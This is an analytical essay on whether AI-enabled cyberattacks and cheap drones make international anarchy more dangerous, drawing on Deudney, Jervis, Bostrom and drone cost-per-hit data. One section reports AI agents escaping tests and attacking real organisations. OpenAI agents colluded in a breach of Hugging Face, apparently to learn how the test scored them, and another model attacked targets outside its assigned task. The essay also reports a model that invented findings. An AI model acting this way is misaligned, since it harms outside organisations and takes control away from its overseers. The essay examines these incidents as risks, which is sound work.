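Jervis divides the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, which mainly affects arms races. The second is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have, which mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war. Many scholars now treat the advantage of striking first as a separate subject and use "offence-defence balance" only for the comparison of spending.

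When offence has the advantage, even a state that only wants to keep what it has may need to behave like an aggressor. European leaders believed in 1914 that offence had the advantage. They expected a short war that would reward whoever moved first, so each side had reason to hurry once war seemed likely. They learned only after the war had begun that trenches and machine guns gave the defence a huge advantage.

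Nuclear weapons show why the two ideas need separate names. They give the attacker an overwhelming advantage in destroying a country, but they favour the defender against an attempt to take territory, as Hanover's imagined missiles would have done. Jervis concluded that the result is equivalent to a world in which defence dominates. Deterrence is also fairly cheap, since in the 1970s the United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack.

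Deudney and Jervis reach nearly opposite conclusions from the same facts. Jervis asks whether a state would ever gain by attacking, and finds that it would not. Deudney asks what would happen if an attack came anyway, through error, madness or a crisis that leaders could not control. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, so an assessment of AI has to consider both how easy it makes destruction and how easy it makes conquest.

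| | Conquest is hard | Conquest is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Destruction is hard** | Tolerable anarchy | Pressure towards empire |
| **Destruction is easy** | The nuclear case, with pressure for union | Unstable rivalry, in which attackers have the advantage |

This table is an inference from Deudney's observation that states have found it easier to destroy but harder to conquer one another. He did not propose its four categories.

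Two kingdoms in 1700, with slow armies and strong fortresses, belong in the top left. The spread of heavy cannon in the late fifteenth century is an example of the top right. Kings could now knock down walls that might once have protected a rebellious baron for months, though they still could not kill a province's population in an afternoon. Where attackers have this kind of advantage, strong rulers tend to absorb weak ones.

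The bottom right would be worse than either. If two nuclear states could each destroy all of the other's missiles by striking first, whichever did so could dictate terms to a disarmed enemy. Each government would know the other could do this, and so would have reason to attack first.

The table assumes that rivals have roughly equal capabilities. If only one state could disarm the others, the likely result would be empire rather than a standoff, even if destruction were easy. The categories also describe pressures rather than outcomes. Nuclear weapons have created pressure for union, but no union has formed so far.

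Some theorists doubt that an advantage for attackers is always bad. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. They do best when defence is strong, since small armies are enough to keep the peace. They do less well when attack is very strong, because war is likely, but the wars are short and do fairly little damage. They do worst in between, where they need large armies to deter each other and fight large wars when deterrence fails.

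That result is plausible when destruction is hard. In the bottom row of the table, though, even a short war may kill millions of people. The model is still a useful warning for AI, because a technology that helps attackers somewhat could leave states worse off than one that helps them a great deal.

Scholars also disagree about whether states can learn much about each other from the offense-defense balance. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) contrasts defensive realists, who think a state can reveal peaceful intentions by choosing defensive weapons, with offensive realists, who think aggressors would fake the signal. If the offensive realists are right, a defensive advantage from AI would protect states that had it but do little to make them trust each other.

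### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the offence-defence balance can change simply because both sides invest more, though people tend to speak of it as a fixed property of a weapon. In many kinds of conflict, they think, extra investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so finishing the wall makes it much more than twice as useful. France left the Maginot Line unfinished along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that if France and Germany had both spent twice as much, the defenders would have done notably better.

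Their second example is software. A "zero day" is a flaw that an attacker has found and the people responsible for the software have not. Suppose a program has ten flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them separately, each finds flaws at random, and the defenders fix everything they find. The number of flaws left for the attackers to use is, on average,

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

where N is the total number of flaws, A is the number the attackers find and D is the number the defenders find. If each side finds one, there is a nine in ten chance that they have found different ones, so the attackers can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the defenders will on average have fixed half of the attackers' five, which leaves 2.5. If each finds all ten, none is left.

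| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Flaws the attackers can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

In this table, both sides do more while their relative skill stays the same, and the attackers' position improves and then collapses. Better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort, so AI that searches code could move both sides down the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect ambiguous, but expected defenders to gain decisively if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones. They also noted that if similar tools led both sides to the same flaws, defenders would benefit sooner.

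The model leaves out two difficulties. Programmers write new code every day, which can introduce new flaws during the contest. A flaw can also remain dangerous after defenders have found it, because a hospital, for example, may run old software for years after the manufacturer has issued a fix. Both difficulties would delay the point at which defenders catch up, and could prevent it if severe enough.

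Defenders also need to be able to cover every route of attack, and in some kinds of conflict they can't. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Suppose each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, and each missile that gets past them hits the ship. With one interceptor per missile, the ship can expect five hits from ten missiles and five hundred from a thousand. To expect fewer than one hit, it needs four interceptors per missile against ten missiles, but ten per missile against a thousand. Defence therefore gets harder as both sides build more, and it never gains the advantage.

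The same reasoning helps explain why nobody has built a reliable defence of cities against a large nuclear attack. Defence against an AI-enabled weapon therefore depends on whether the weak points are few enough for a defender to protect them all. Software may meet this condition in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defence against drone swarms might too, since defending drones can hover around a target and fight several attackers in turn, but they were far from certain.

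Even if defenders eventually win, states have to survive the period when attackers have the advantage. The danger during that period depends on how much harm an attacker can do with one success. Society can tolerate two or three usable flaws for some years if they let thieves steal money from a bank. If one flaw let someone kill a million people, an average of 0.9 flaws would be far too many, and an eventual fall to zero would not help much.

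### A rival test

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from a similar worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) but sets a different standard. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

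In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to act together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as either the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts more than a decade.

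Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or get rid of all the glass, and sooner or later some people would use it. The easier attacks are, the less destructive each one has to be to make the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could spend the year making a disease that killed billions, the world would be vulnerable even if only one group succeeded.

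Bostrom's standard is stricter than Deudney's in some ways. Deudney asks what rivals could do to each other, while Bostrom asks what would almost certainly happen if nothing changed. Deudney thinks the atomic bomb was enough to make anarchy intolerable, but Bostrom counts it as a grey ball because making one requires material that is hard to produce. A war that destroyed two countries and killed two hundred million people could also fall below Bostrom's threshold, though on Deudney's theory those countries would have needed a government over them.

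In another way Bostrom's standard is looser than Deudney's, since a long economic collapse would meet it even if few people died by violence. A cyberattack could in principle devastate civilisation by Bostrom's definition without creating what Deudney calls intense violence interdependence. Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

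Bostrom also describes a danger, "safe first strike", that the six-part test could miss. He imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and a nuclear explosion could disable other warheads from much further away. The side that attacked first would then have survived fairly well, or might have believed it would. War would have been much more likely in this world, even though its bombs would be no more powerful than the real ones and Deudney would grade the interdependence as intense in both worlds.

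Suppose a government expects to lose 100 million people if its rival strikes first but only one million if it strikes first itself. If it thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the rival is about to attack, it would lose an average of two million people by waiting and one million by attacking. A government that cared only about its own people would therefore attack, even though it thought its rival almost certainly would not. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to suspect the other. But if the rival could always retaliate and kill 100 million, attacking would bring about the loss the government feared, so it would do better to wait.

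Anyone who applies the six-part test to AI should therefore also ask whether AI gives an advantage to whoever moves first. For example, a system that found hidden missiles might be more dangerous than a new bomb, even if it killed nobody directly.

### Small groups and the states around them

In Theory Talks, Deudney uses the word omniviolence for what would happen if nuclear weapons leaked to groups outside any government's control, which states could not readily deter. If AI helped such groups kill on a similar scale without nuclear weapons, states would face the same problem.

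The number of possible attackers can matter more than how willing each one is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers act independently and that each of nine nuclear states has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a catastrophic attack in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year would be about 0.9 per cent. If a million people could each cause the same catastrophe, and each was a thousand times less likely than a state to do it, the chance would be about 63 per cent. Deterring almost everybody is therefore no longer enough when very many people have the means.

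This is a problem for relations between states as well as for the police, because a dangerous group in one country could kill people in another. If every government could stop such groups at home, states could go on living in anarchy much as before. But each government would depend on all the others to do so, and one that neglected its policing, or was too poor to do it properly, would endanger people everywhere.

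A state that felt threatened in this way might demand the right to inspect its neighbour, or invade. In September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda killed nearly three thousand people in the United States. The Taliban government in Afghanistan refused to hand over the group's leaders, and American forces began bombing the country less than four weeks after the attacks. A small group had in effect started a war between states, though its attack was far less destructive than a nuclear one.

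Deterrence between states would also weaken, since it depends on knowing whom to punish. If nobody could tell who had destroyed a city, its government might do nothing, which would encourage other attackers, or it might retaliate against the wrong country. A hostile state could also attack in secret and let a terrorist group take the blame. These effects follow from combining Deudney's idea of omniviolence with his account of anarchy, though he does not describe them in the interview.

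Ordinary cooperation between governments may be enough to deal with violent groups. Governments already share intelligence, extradite suspects and guard nuclear material without a common authority over them. This has worked tolerably well while few groups have had the means to kill more than a few thousand people at a time. It would be much less reassuring if many groups could kill millions, because one government's refusal to cooperate could then lead to a catastrophe for all the others.

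To solve the problem, a union of states would need to prevent its members from fighting each other and also have some assurance about what people were doing inside each member's territory. For the most extreme cases, Bostrom thinks civilisation would need constant surveillance of everyone in the world, which would give whoever ran it enormous power and bring back the danger of hierarchy. He also says narrower measures, such as background checks and monitoring for staff in certain laboratories, could partly protect against particular threats.

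## Do AI-enabled cyberattacks count as violence?

Deudney's scale measures only bodily harm, so a cyberattack counts only if it makes a machine hurt people or stops a machine that was keeping them alive.

In Breaking Defense's *Cyberwar Is Over-Hyped* (2013), Jason Healey, a former White House cybersecurity aide, applied a similar standard. He said there would be cyberwar "when there's dead people", and that nobody had died yet. He warned that the risk would grow as people used networks to control more power generators, aircraft, cars and houses. At least one patient has since died after an attack that disrupted hospital care, so the dispute is now mostly about how many people such attacks could kill.

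### Three attacks

Stuxnet was a program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, by changing how fast they spun. It probably wrecked about a thousand of them, but there are no reports of injuries. Researchers discovered the program in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel. *The better angels of our digital nature* (Egloff and Shires, 2021) recounts that an agent carried it into the plant on a USB drive because the plant's control network had no connection to the internet.

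In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for one to six hours. A year later, a second attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. Nobody has documented a death from either attack.

In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Two hospital trusts had to postpone more than 10,000 appointments. One of them, King's College Hospital, said a year later that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result.

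### Is it violence to break a machine?

Thomas Rid (2013), in *More Attacks, Less Violence*, argues that code "does not come with its own explosive charge". An attacker who wants to destroy something has to use energy that is already in the target, such as the spin of a centrifuge. Rid thinks that cyberattacks are sabotage, espionage or subversion rather than war. For him, an act of war has to be political, at least potentially lethal, and a means of imposing one's will on an opponent.

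He goes further and says that cyberattacks make conflict less violent, because they let people spy on and sabotage each other without hurting anyone. Stuxnet supports this claim, since the obvious alternative was to bomb Natanz, which would probably have killed some of the people working there.

In *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, John Stone (2012) replies that Rid conflates force, violence and lethality. In 1943 American bombers twice attacked the German town of Schweinfurt to destroy its ball-bearing factories. The raids killed 479 people on the ground, but Stone points out that these deaths were incidental. If war has to aim at killing, the raids were not acts of war, which is absurd. He concludes that an act of war can damage things rather than people.

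Stone also answers the objection that typing takes hardly any force. Sliding a stiletto between someone's ribs takes little force either, but the blade concentrates it enough to kill. Similarly, a few keystrokes can start a very violent series of events if they reach the right machine.

Stone is right about the word "war", since few people would call the Schweinfurt raids anything else. But Deudney is asking about physical harm to people, and two countries that only destroyed each other's factories could live in a tolerable anarchy. Stone's stiletto example is more relevant to Deudney's question, because it implies that the harm depends on which machine the attacker reaches. Rid similarly writes that an attacker must turn the target into a weapon. His account fits the London case less well, because the criminals released no energy at Synnovis and contributed to a death by withholding something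 that patients needed.

Egloff and Shires think both men define violence too narrowly. Their own definition is intentional, proximate harm to a person's body or emotional life, or to a community. By "intentional" they mean that a reasonable observer would have foreseen the harm. A government that spies on exiles and frightens them into silence is violent on this definition, even if it never arrests anyone. Damage to property counts only when it also harms people in one of these ways.

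The table applies these definitions to the three cases. None of these scholars graded all three.

| Attack | Rid | Stone | Egloff and Shires | Known harm to bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Sabotage | Violence, because it broke machines | Violence only if people suffered too | None |
| Ukraine's power cuts | Sabotage | Borderline, because it mostly switched things off | Violence, if the attackers could foresee fear or hardship | No documented deaths |
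| London blood tests | Crime | Violent in effect, but not war, because the aim was money | Violence, because harm to patients was foreseeable | One death, with several causes |

The wider definition is useful for judging what governments do to their own people. Deudney worries about unchecked rule as much as about anarchy, and spyware makes it easier for a government to control its critics at home and abroad. But the definition is a poor guide to when states need a common government. Egloff and Shires set no lower limit on how much harm counts as violence, so almost every pair of states would constantly be doing violence to each other, including many that live together safely enough. They also agree with Rid that cyberattacks rarely injure anyone. Counting deaths and injuries, including the indirect ones that Rid tends to leave out, therefore suits Deudney's purpose better.

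### From an intrusion to a death

Most people who die because of a cyberattack will die from the loss of something they depend on. Without electricity, people freeze in winter, and home ventilators stop when their batteries run out. Without treatment, drinking water can spread disease. Milwaukee's water filters failed to stop a parasite in 1993, and the resulting outbreak made about 400,000 people ill and killed more than 50. Without working computers, hospitals send ambulances elsewhere and doctors wait for test results.

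Hospital deaths are hard to attribute to a cyberattack because the patients were already ill. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) therefore compared hospitals that had suffered ransomware attacks with hospitals that had not. It estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. Younger patients presumably died too, which would make the true total higher, but the attacks still killed far fewer people than a single night of conventional bombing could in 1945.

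An attacker who wants to kill many people has to get through several stages, and most attempts fail at one of them. The first stage is gaining access to the target's controls. In a power station or chemical plant, these are often on a separate network, and sometimes, as at Natanz, someone has to go there in person to reach them.

Next, the attack has to work on equipment that the attacker may never have seen. Rid calls such physical damage specialised and bespoke, and the people behind Stuxnet built test centrifuges in the United States to prepare for it. In 2017, intruders tampered with the systems meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas leaks at a Saudi petrochemical plant, but an error in their program caused the plant to shut down safely.

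Victims can usually reverse a cyberattack that only turns equipment off. Ukraine's engineers ended the 2015 power cut by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand.

Finally, the failure has to last longer than people's reserves. A hospital has generators and fuel, a town has water in its tanks, and a house stays warm for some hours after the heating stops. In January 2024, a cyberattack left about 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv without heating for almost two days in freezing weather, but no deaths were reported. Longer failures can be much deadlier. When a winter storm cut off power to about 4.5 million homes in Texas in February 2021, some for as long as four days, the state counted 246 deaths, most of them from cold, though the storm would have killed some of these people even if the power had stayed on.

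Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting in, a 20 per cent chance of then making the equipment fail, a 10 per cent chance that nobody can repair it quickly, and a 10 per cent chance that the failure outlasts people's reserves. The chance of a deadly outcome is 0.1 per cent. If AI raised the first two figures to 90 per cent each, the chance would be about 0.8 per cent, which is still small. But AI might also let the attacker try a hundred separate targets with the effort of attacking one. The chance of at least one deadly outcome would then be about 56 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hundred attempts at the original odds.

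### Damage that doesn't last

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke doubts that cyberattacks can achieve what states use war for, even if they count as violence. States fight to conquer territory or to hurt an opponent until it gives way. Hackers cannot occupy territory, and Gartzke thinks they can rarely coerce an opponent either, because victims can repair most of the damage quickly.

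Gartzke asks readers to imagine that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor with bombs that only disabled ships for a few days or weeks. Unless Japan could have invaded the United States in that time, it would have gained nothing from enraging the Americans. Gartzke says the effects of cyberattacks are also temporary, so they matter mainly when the attacker can use troops or missiles while the confusion lasts.

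Cyberattacks are also difficult to use as threats. When the United States revealed its stealth aircraft, other countries could do little about them for years, so the aircraft made a good threat. But if a government threatens to shut down a rival's phone network, the rival may think it is bluffing unless it gives proof, and the proof would show the rival which weakness to fix. Gartzke calls such capabilities "use and lose".

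Ukraine's experience mostly supports Gartzke's view that cyberattacks play a supporting role in war. Russian hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but Russia won no visible concessions. After the full invasion, Russia relied on missiles and drones, which Ukraine's prime minister said had disabled almost half of the country's energy system by November 2022. Russian hackers caused another power cut that October, during a wave of missile strikes. Stuxnet permanently damaged equipment but only delayed Iran's programme, and Iran went on to build more centrifuges.

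Gartzke concludes that cyberattacks favour states that are already strong, since only they can follow up with force. Jon Lindsay reached a similar view from the Stuxnet case. According to the Cato Institute's summary of his 2013 study, he disputes both that the internet gives weaker actors an advantage and that attack is getting easier while defence gets harder.

AI could weaken parts of this argument. If a government could find new flaws in a rival's systems every week, it could reveal one as proof and keep the rest. It could also attack again as soon as engineers finished repairs, so that short failures added up to a long one. Both possibilities depend on attackers finding flaws faster than defenders remove them, and defenders have the same tools. Gartzke's reasoning also covers only attackers who want something from their victims, so it does not apply to a group that simply wants people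 to die and has no interest in their surrender.

### What AI has changed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

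This is good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack without help, but weaker evidence about real targets, because no defenders were watching the simulated network and the model was not penalized for doing things that would have set off alarms. The institute also simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which is closer to what physical damage requires. Mythos Preview failed that test in April, when it got stuck in the ordinary computers before it reached the industrial equipment. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had succeeded in some attempts.

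Models are improving quickly. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks they can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length grows almost threefold in a year, and at the second, almost sixfold. The newest models were already above the faster trend. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework.

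People have also used AI in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic called this the first reported espionage campaign that AI had largely run. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not check much of this.

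The campaign was espionage, where one would expect AI to help first. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI works best in orderly settings with plenty of data and many chances to practise. Shared computer networks meet these conditions much better than war does. The article adds that conflicts inside such networks tend to be slow and inconclusive, unlike the quick victories people imagine AI will bring.

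A model can practise breaking into office computers millions of times, because copies of the software are widely available. It has far fewer chances to practise on a particular turbine or water plant, each of which has its own equipment and staff. AI has therefore improved attackers' access a great deal and the reliability of their attacks somewhat. It has done least to stop people from repairing the damage or living off their reserves. The simulated control system is the main evidence that this could change, though it doesn't test how real engineers would respond.

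AI has also reduced the number of skilled people an attacker needs, which undermines the view that only strong states can mount serious operations. A small group would still struggle to follow a cyberattack with missiles, but it wouldn't need them if its only aim was to close hospitals.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their cyber skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

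Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that one model released a harmful program that ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI said that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused training of its latest models.

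A British test suggests that these were more than configuration mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute gave an early version of GPT-6 Astra a task inside a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, though nobody had asked it to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The rate might be much lower with the safeguards on.

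Published accounts of the real incidents describe compromised computers rather than injured people. Even if somebody had been hurt, Egloff and Shires might not call the incidents violent, because it would be unclear who intended or foresaw the harm. Deudney is concerned with harm to bodies, which includes a patient's death even if the attack that caused it was accidental.

The incidents are relevant to anarchy because they add a kind of attacker that governments cannot deter. Threats can deter another government, and sometimes criminals, but not an agent that has escaped from a test. A government can only hold the company responsible, and if the company is in a rival country, it has to rely on the rival to do that. It might also mistake the attack for a deliberate one. A paper from the European think tank interface proposes seven "red flags" for irresponsible cyber operations by states, which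 include causing physical injuries and losing control of an operation. The 2026 incidents suggest that companies need a similar rule about losing control.

### How the capacity scores

Cyberattacks fit three of the six parts of the test very well. An attacker can be on the other side of the world. Attacks are cheap, and AI is making them cheaper. There were already many possible attackers, as criminal gangs' regular attacks on hospitals show, and the number grows each time a capable model becomes freely available.

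AI-enabled cyberattacks are slower than they seem. Code crosses the world in under a second, but attackers may spend months getting into position, and the people who lose power or water are in danger hours or days later. This delay often leaves enough time to respond. For example, a city whose grid has failed can open heated shelters and bring in generators.

Cyberattacks rank low on the number of people they could kill. A hospital's own investigation linked one death to an attack, and the American statistics suggest a few dozen more. Even with a generous allowance for undetected cases, the total would be far below the number of people either side in an ordinary war can kill in a week.

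Defence is harder to judge, because it depends partly on who gets the best models first and how quickly people install fixes. But a defender can keep people alive without keeping every intruder out. Most people will be fine if engineers restore 90 per cent of a country's electricity within a day, whereas a large nuclear attack would ruin the country even if missile defences stopped 90 per cent of it.

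Cyberattacks can be violent in Deudney's sense, but judging by his scale, a single attack creates only weak violence interdependence. Conventional bombing ranks higher on that scale, and it has not by itself made anarchy intolerable for the whole planet.

### Many attacks at once

That grade depends on help being available from somewhere else. In 2015, Ukraine's engineers had fuel, working vehicles and a national grid to reconnect to. If an attacker cut power, phones and water across a whole country, each failure would make the others harder to fix. Power companies need phones to coordinate repairs, phone masts need electricity once their batteries run down, and water plants need both.

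Labour used to be the main obstacle to such an attack, because each target needed its own team of specialists. AI removes much of this obstacle, since anyone who can run one capable agent can run a thousand if they can pay for the computing power. Scholars disagreed about the likely death toll long before AI made the question urgent. Egloff and Shires quote the military historian Martin van Creveld, who wrote in 2002 that attacks on power grids or stock markets could "lead to the deaths of millions". They also quote Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, who saw little sign in 2012 that a full-scale attack could kill as many people as flu does in a normal year.

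Accidents give some idea of what would happen. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide at once, including many in hospitals and airports. Most organisations recovered within days. In April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Engineers restored nearly all of it by the next morning, partly with electricity from France and Morocco, and news reports linked fewer than a dozen deaths to the blackout. Systems that fail simultaneously can therefore still recover quickly. Attackers could do more damage than an accident by choosing their moment and striking again during the recovery, but they would have to keep doing it for weeks.

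Puerto Rico shows how deadly a long power failure can be. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of the island's grid in September 2017, and some areas had no power for most of a year. A government-commissioned study estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months, in a population of around 3.3 million. At the same rate, about 0.09 per cent, roughly 300,000 Americans would die. That figure could be too high, because some of Puerto Rico's victims died from other effects of the hurricane. It could also be too low, because Puerto Rico got help from the mainland, and a whole continent without power would have no similar source of help.

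Three hundred thousand deaths would be a far worse catastrophe than any cyberattack so far, and would justify calling the interdependence strong. But the United States would still have more than 99.9 per cent of its people and almost certainly a government. The failure would have to last until food ran out across most of the country to do as much harm as nuclear states can do to each other.

An attacker could cause that only by destroying equipment that takes a long time to replace. Such destruction is physically possible: in a 2007 test, the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending it harmful commands. Large transformers often take two years or more to replace, and no country keeps enough spares to rebuild its whole grid. If AI let an attacker destroy hundreds of them at once, quick repair would no longer protect people, and Gartzke's claim that the damage is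 temporary would fail. Nobody has shown that this is possible against real grids, where protective devices disconnect much of the equipment before it breaks and the design varies from site to site. A demonstration that it is possible is the result to watch for, and would be much more important than another record on a simulated office network.

If a cyberattack caused a national blackout in a nuclear state, that state might also respond with missiles before it knew how many people had died. It could take the attack for the start of an invasion, particularly if it had lost contact with some of its forces. Millions of people could die in the resulting war, even if the blackout itself had killed only a few hundred.

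## How cheap have drones made killing at a distance?

A drone carries its own explosive, so drone attacks count as violence on Deudney's scale. They also give the best measurements of how far technology has cut the cost of killing at a distance, because Russia and Ukraine have used millions of drones and Ukraine counts its hits from video. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles flies into the target.

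Ukraine built 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022. It then ran short of artillery shells and built about 300,000 in 2023, 1.7 million in 2024 and 3 million in 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Ukrajinská ekonomika prošla výraznou „dronizací“*. By early 2026 its factories could make more than 8 million a year. Actual output is less certain. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports a plan for 8 to 9 million in 2026, but The Times, as quoted in Charter97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026), expected about 4.5 million.

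Estimates of Russian production vary as much. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says Russia made about 2 million drones in 2025. Ukrainian government figures in Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026) imply about 4 million. In June 2026 a Russian deputy prime minister said manufacturers could make more than 15,000 a day, according to Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026).

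### The price of a hit

Most drones miss, so an attacker's cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by the share that hit. A basic FPV drone costs about $500, according to CEPA, a think tank. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* reports that Ukraine's defence minister said drones made 819,737 successful strikes in 2025, all confirmed by video. Dividing those strikes by the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine built that year gives a hit rate of about 27 per cent, or about $1,800 per hit.

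Both figures are rough. Larger drones that drop bombs and fly home made some of the hits, so the true rate for FPV drones could be lower. It could also be higher, because Ukraine had not used every drone it built by the end of the year.

Many hits don't injure anyone. Hodunova (2026), in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*, reports official figures of more than a million hits by mid-July and 193,500 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded. That is roughly one casualty for every five hits, so at $1,800 per hit a casualty costs about $9,000 in drones. Ukraine also signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $39,000 per casualty. The true cost is probably between the two, because the $9,000 figure leaves out pilots, scouting drones and radios, while the $39,000 figure includes drones that had not yet arrived and drones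 for other jobs.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says drones now hit about 90 per cent of targets. Ukrainian units have a reason to count generously, because they earn points for verified strikes and exchange them for equipment, as the ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* explains. Jajcay (2025), who volunteered on an FPV team for six months, rates drones less highly in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* summarises his view that most drones struck targets that something else had already damaged, and that the drone was the main weapon in fewer than a tenth of missions. He saw one part of the front in 2024 and 2025, so his experience doesn't refute the later national figures. But a drone that finishes off a damaged tank still counts as a hit, so the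 official count probably exaggerates how much of the damage drones do.

Mortars can be cheaper than drones at short range. A mortar shell costs about $100 and an FPV hit costs as much as 18 shells, so the mortar is cheaper if more than one shell in 18 hits. A mortar team can also start hitting a target in about five minutes, while a typical FPV strike takes about 15. But mortars reach only a few kilometres, and the larger guns that reach 10 to 25 kilometres use much more expensive shells. Robotics Press' *Ukraine's Drone Advantage Materializes Through 11,000 Daily Missions* gives $2,000 to $8,000 per shell, which is at best a rough guide. At those prices, a single shell costs more than an FPV hit, and Meduza (2025) reports that most of the thousands of shells fired in 2022 did no damage to the enemy.

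For targets hundreds of kilometres away, Russia mainly uses the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that carries 40 kilograms of explosive up to 2,000 kilometres. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* puts its price at about $35,000 and finds that it was the most cost-effective weapon in Russia's long-range arsenal from 2022 to 2024, even though fewer than a tenth hit their targets. By December 2025, 28 per cent of armed Shahed-type drones were getting through, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. Ukraine's own long-range drones cost $20,000 to $80,000, and dev.ua reports that about 10 out of every 100 to 150 reach a well-defended target.

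| Weapon | Approximate range | Price | Share that hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic FPV drone | 20 km | $500 | 27% | $1,800 |
| Shahed, 2022–2024 | 2,000 km | $35,000 | Under 10% | Over $350,000 |
| Shahed, December 2025 | 2,000 km | $35,000 | 28% | $125,000 |
| Ukrainian long-range drone against strong defences | Hundreds of km | $20,000–80,000 | 7–10% | $200,000–1.2 million |
| Russia's most cost-effective missile | Hundreds of km | Varies | Varies | About $1 million |

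A hit from a Shahed therefore costs at least 70 times as much as a hit from an FPV drone. Killing has become extremely cheap within about 20 kilometres of the attacker and only moderately cheap beyond that.

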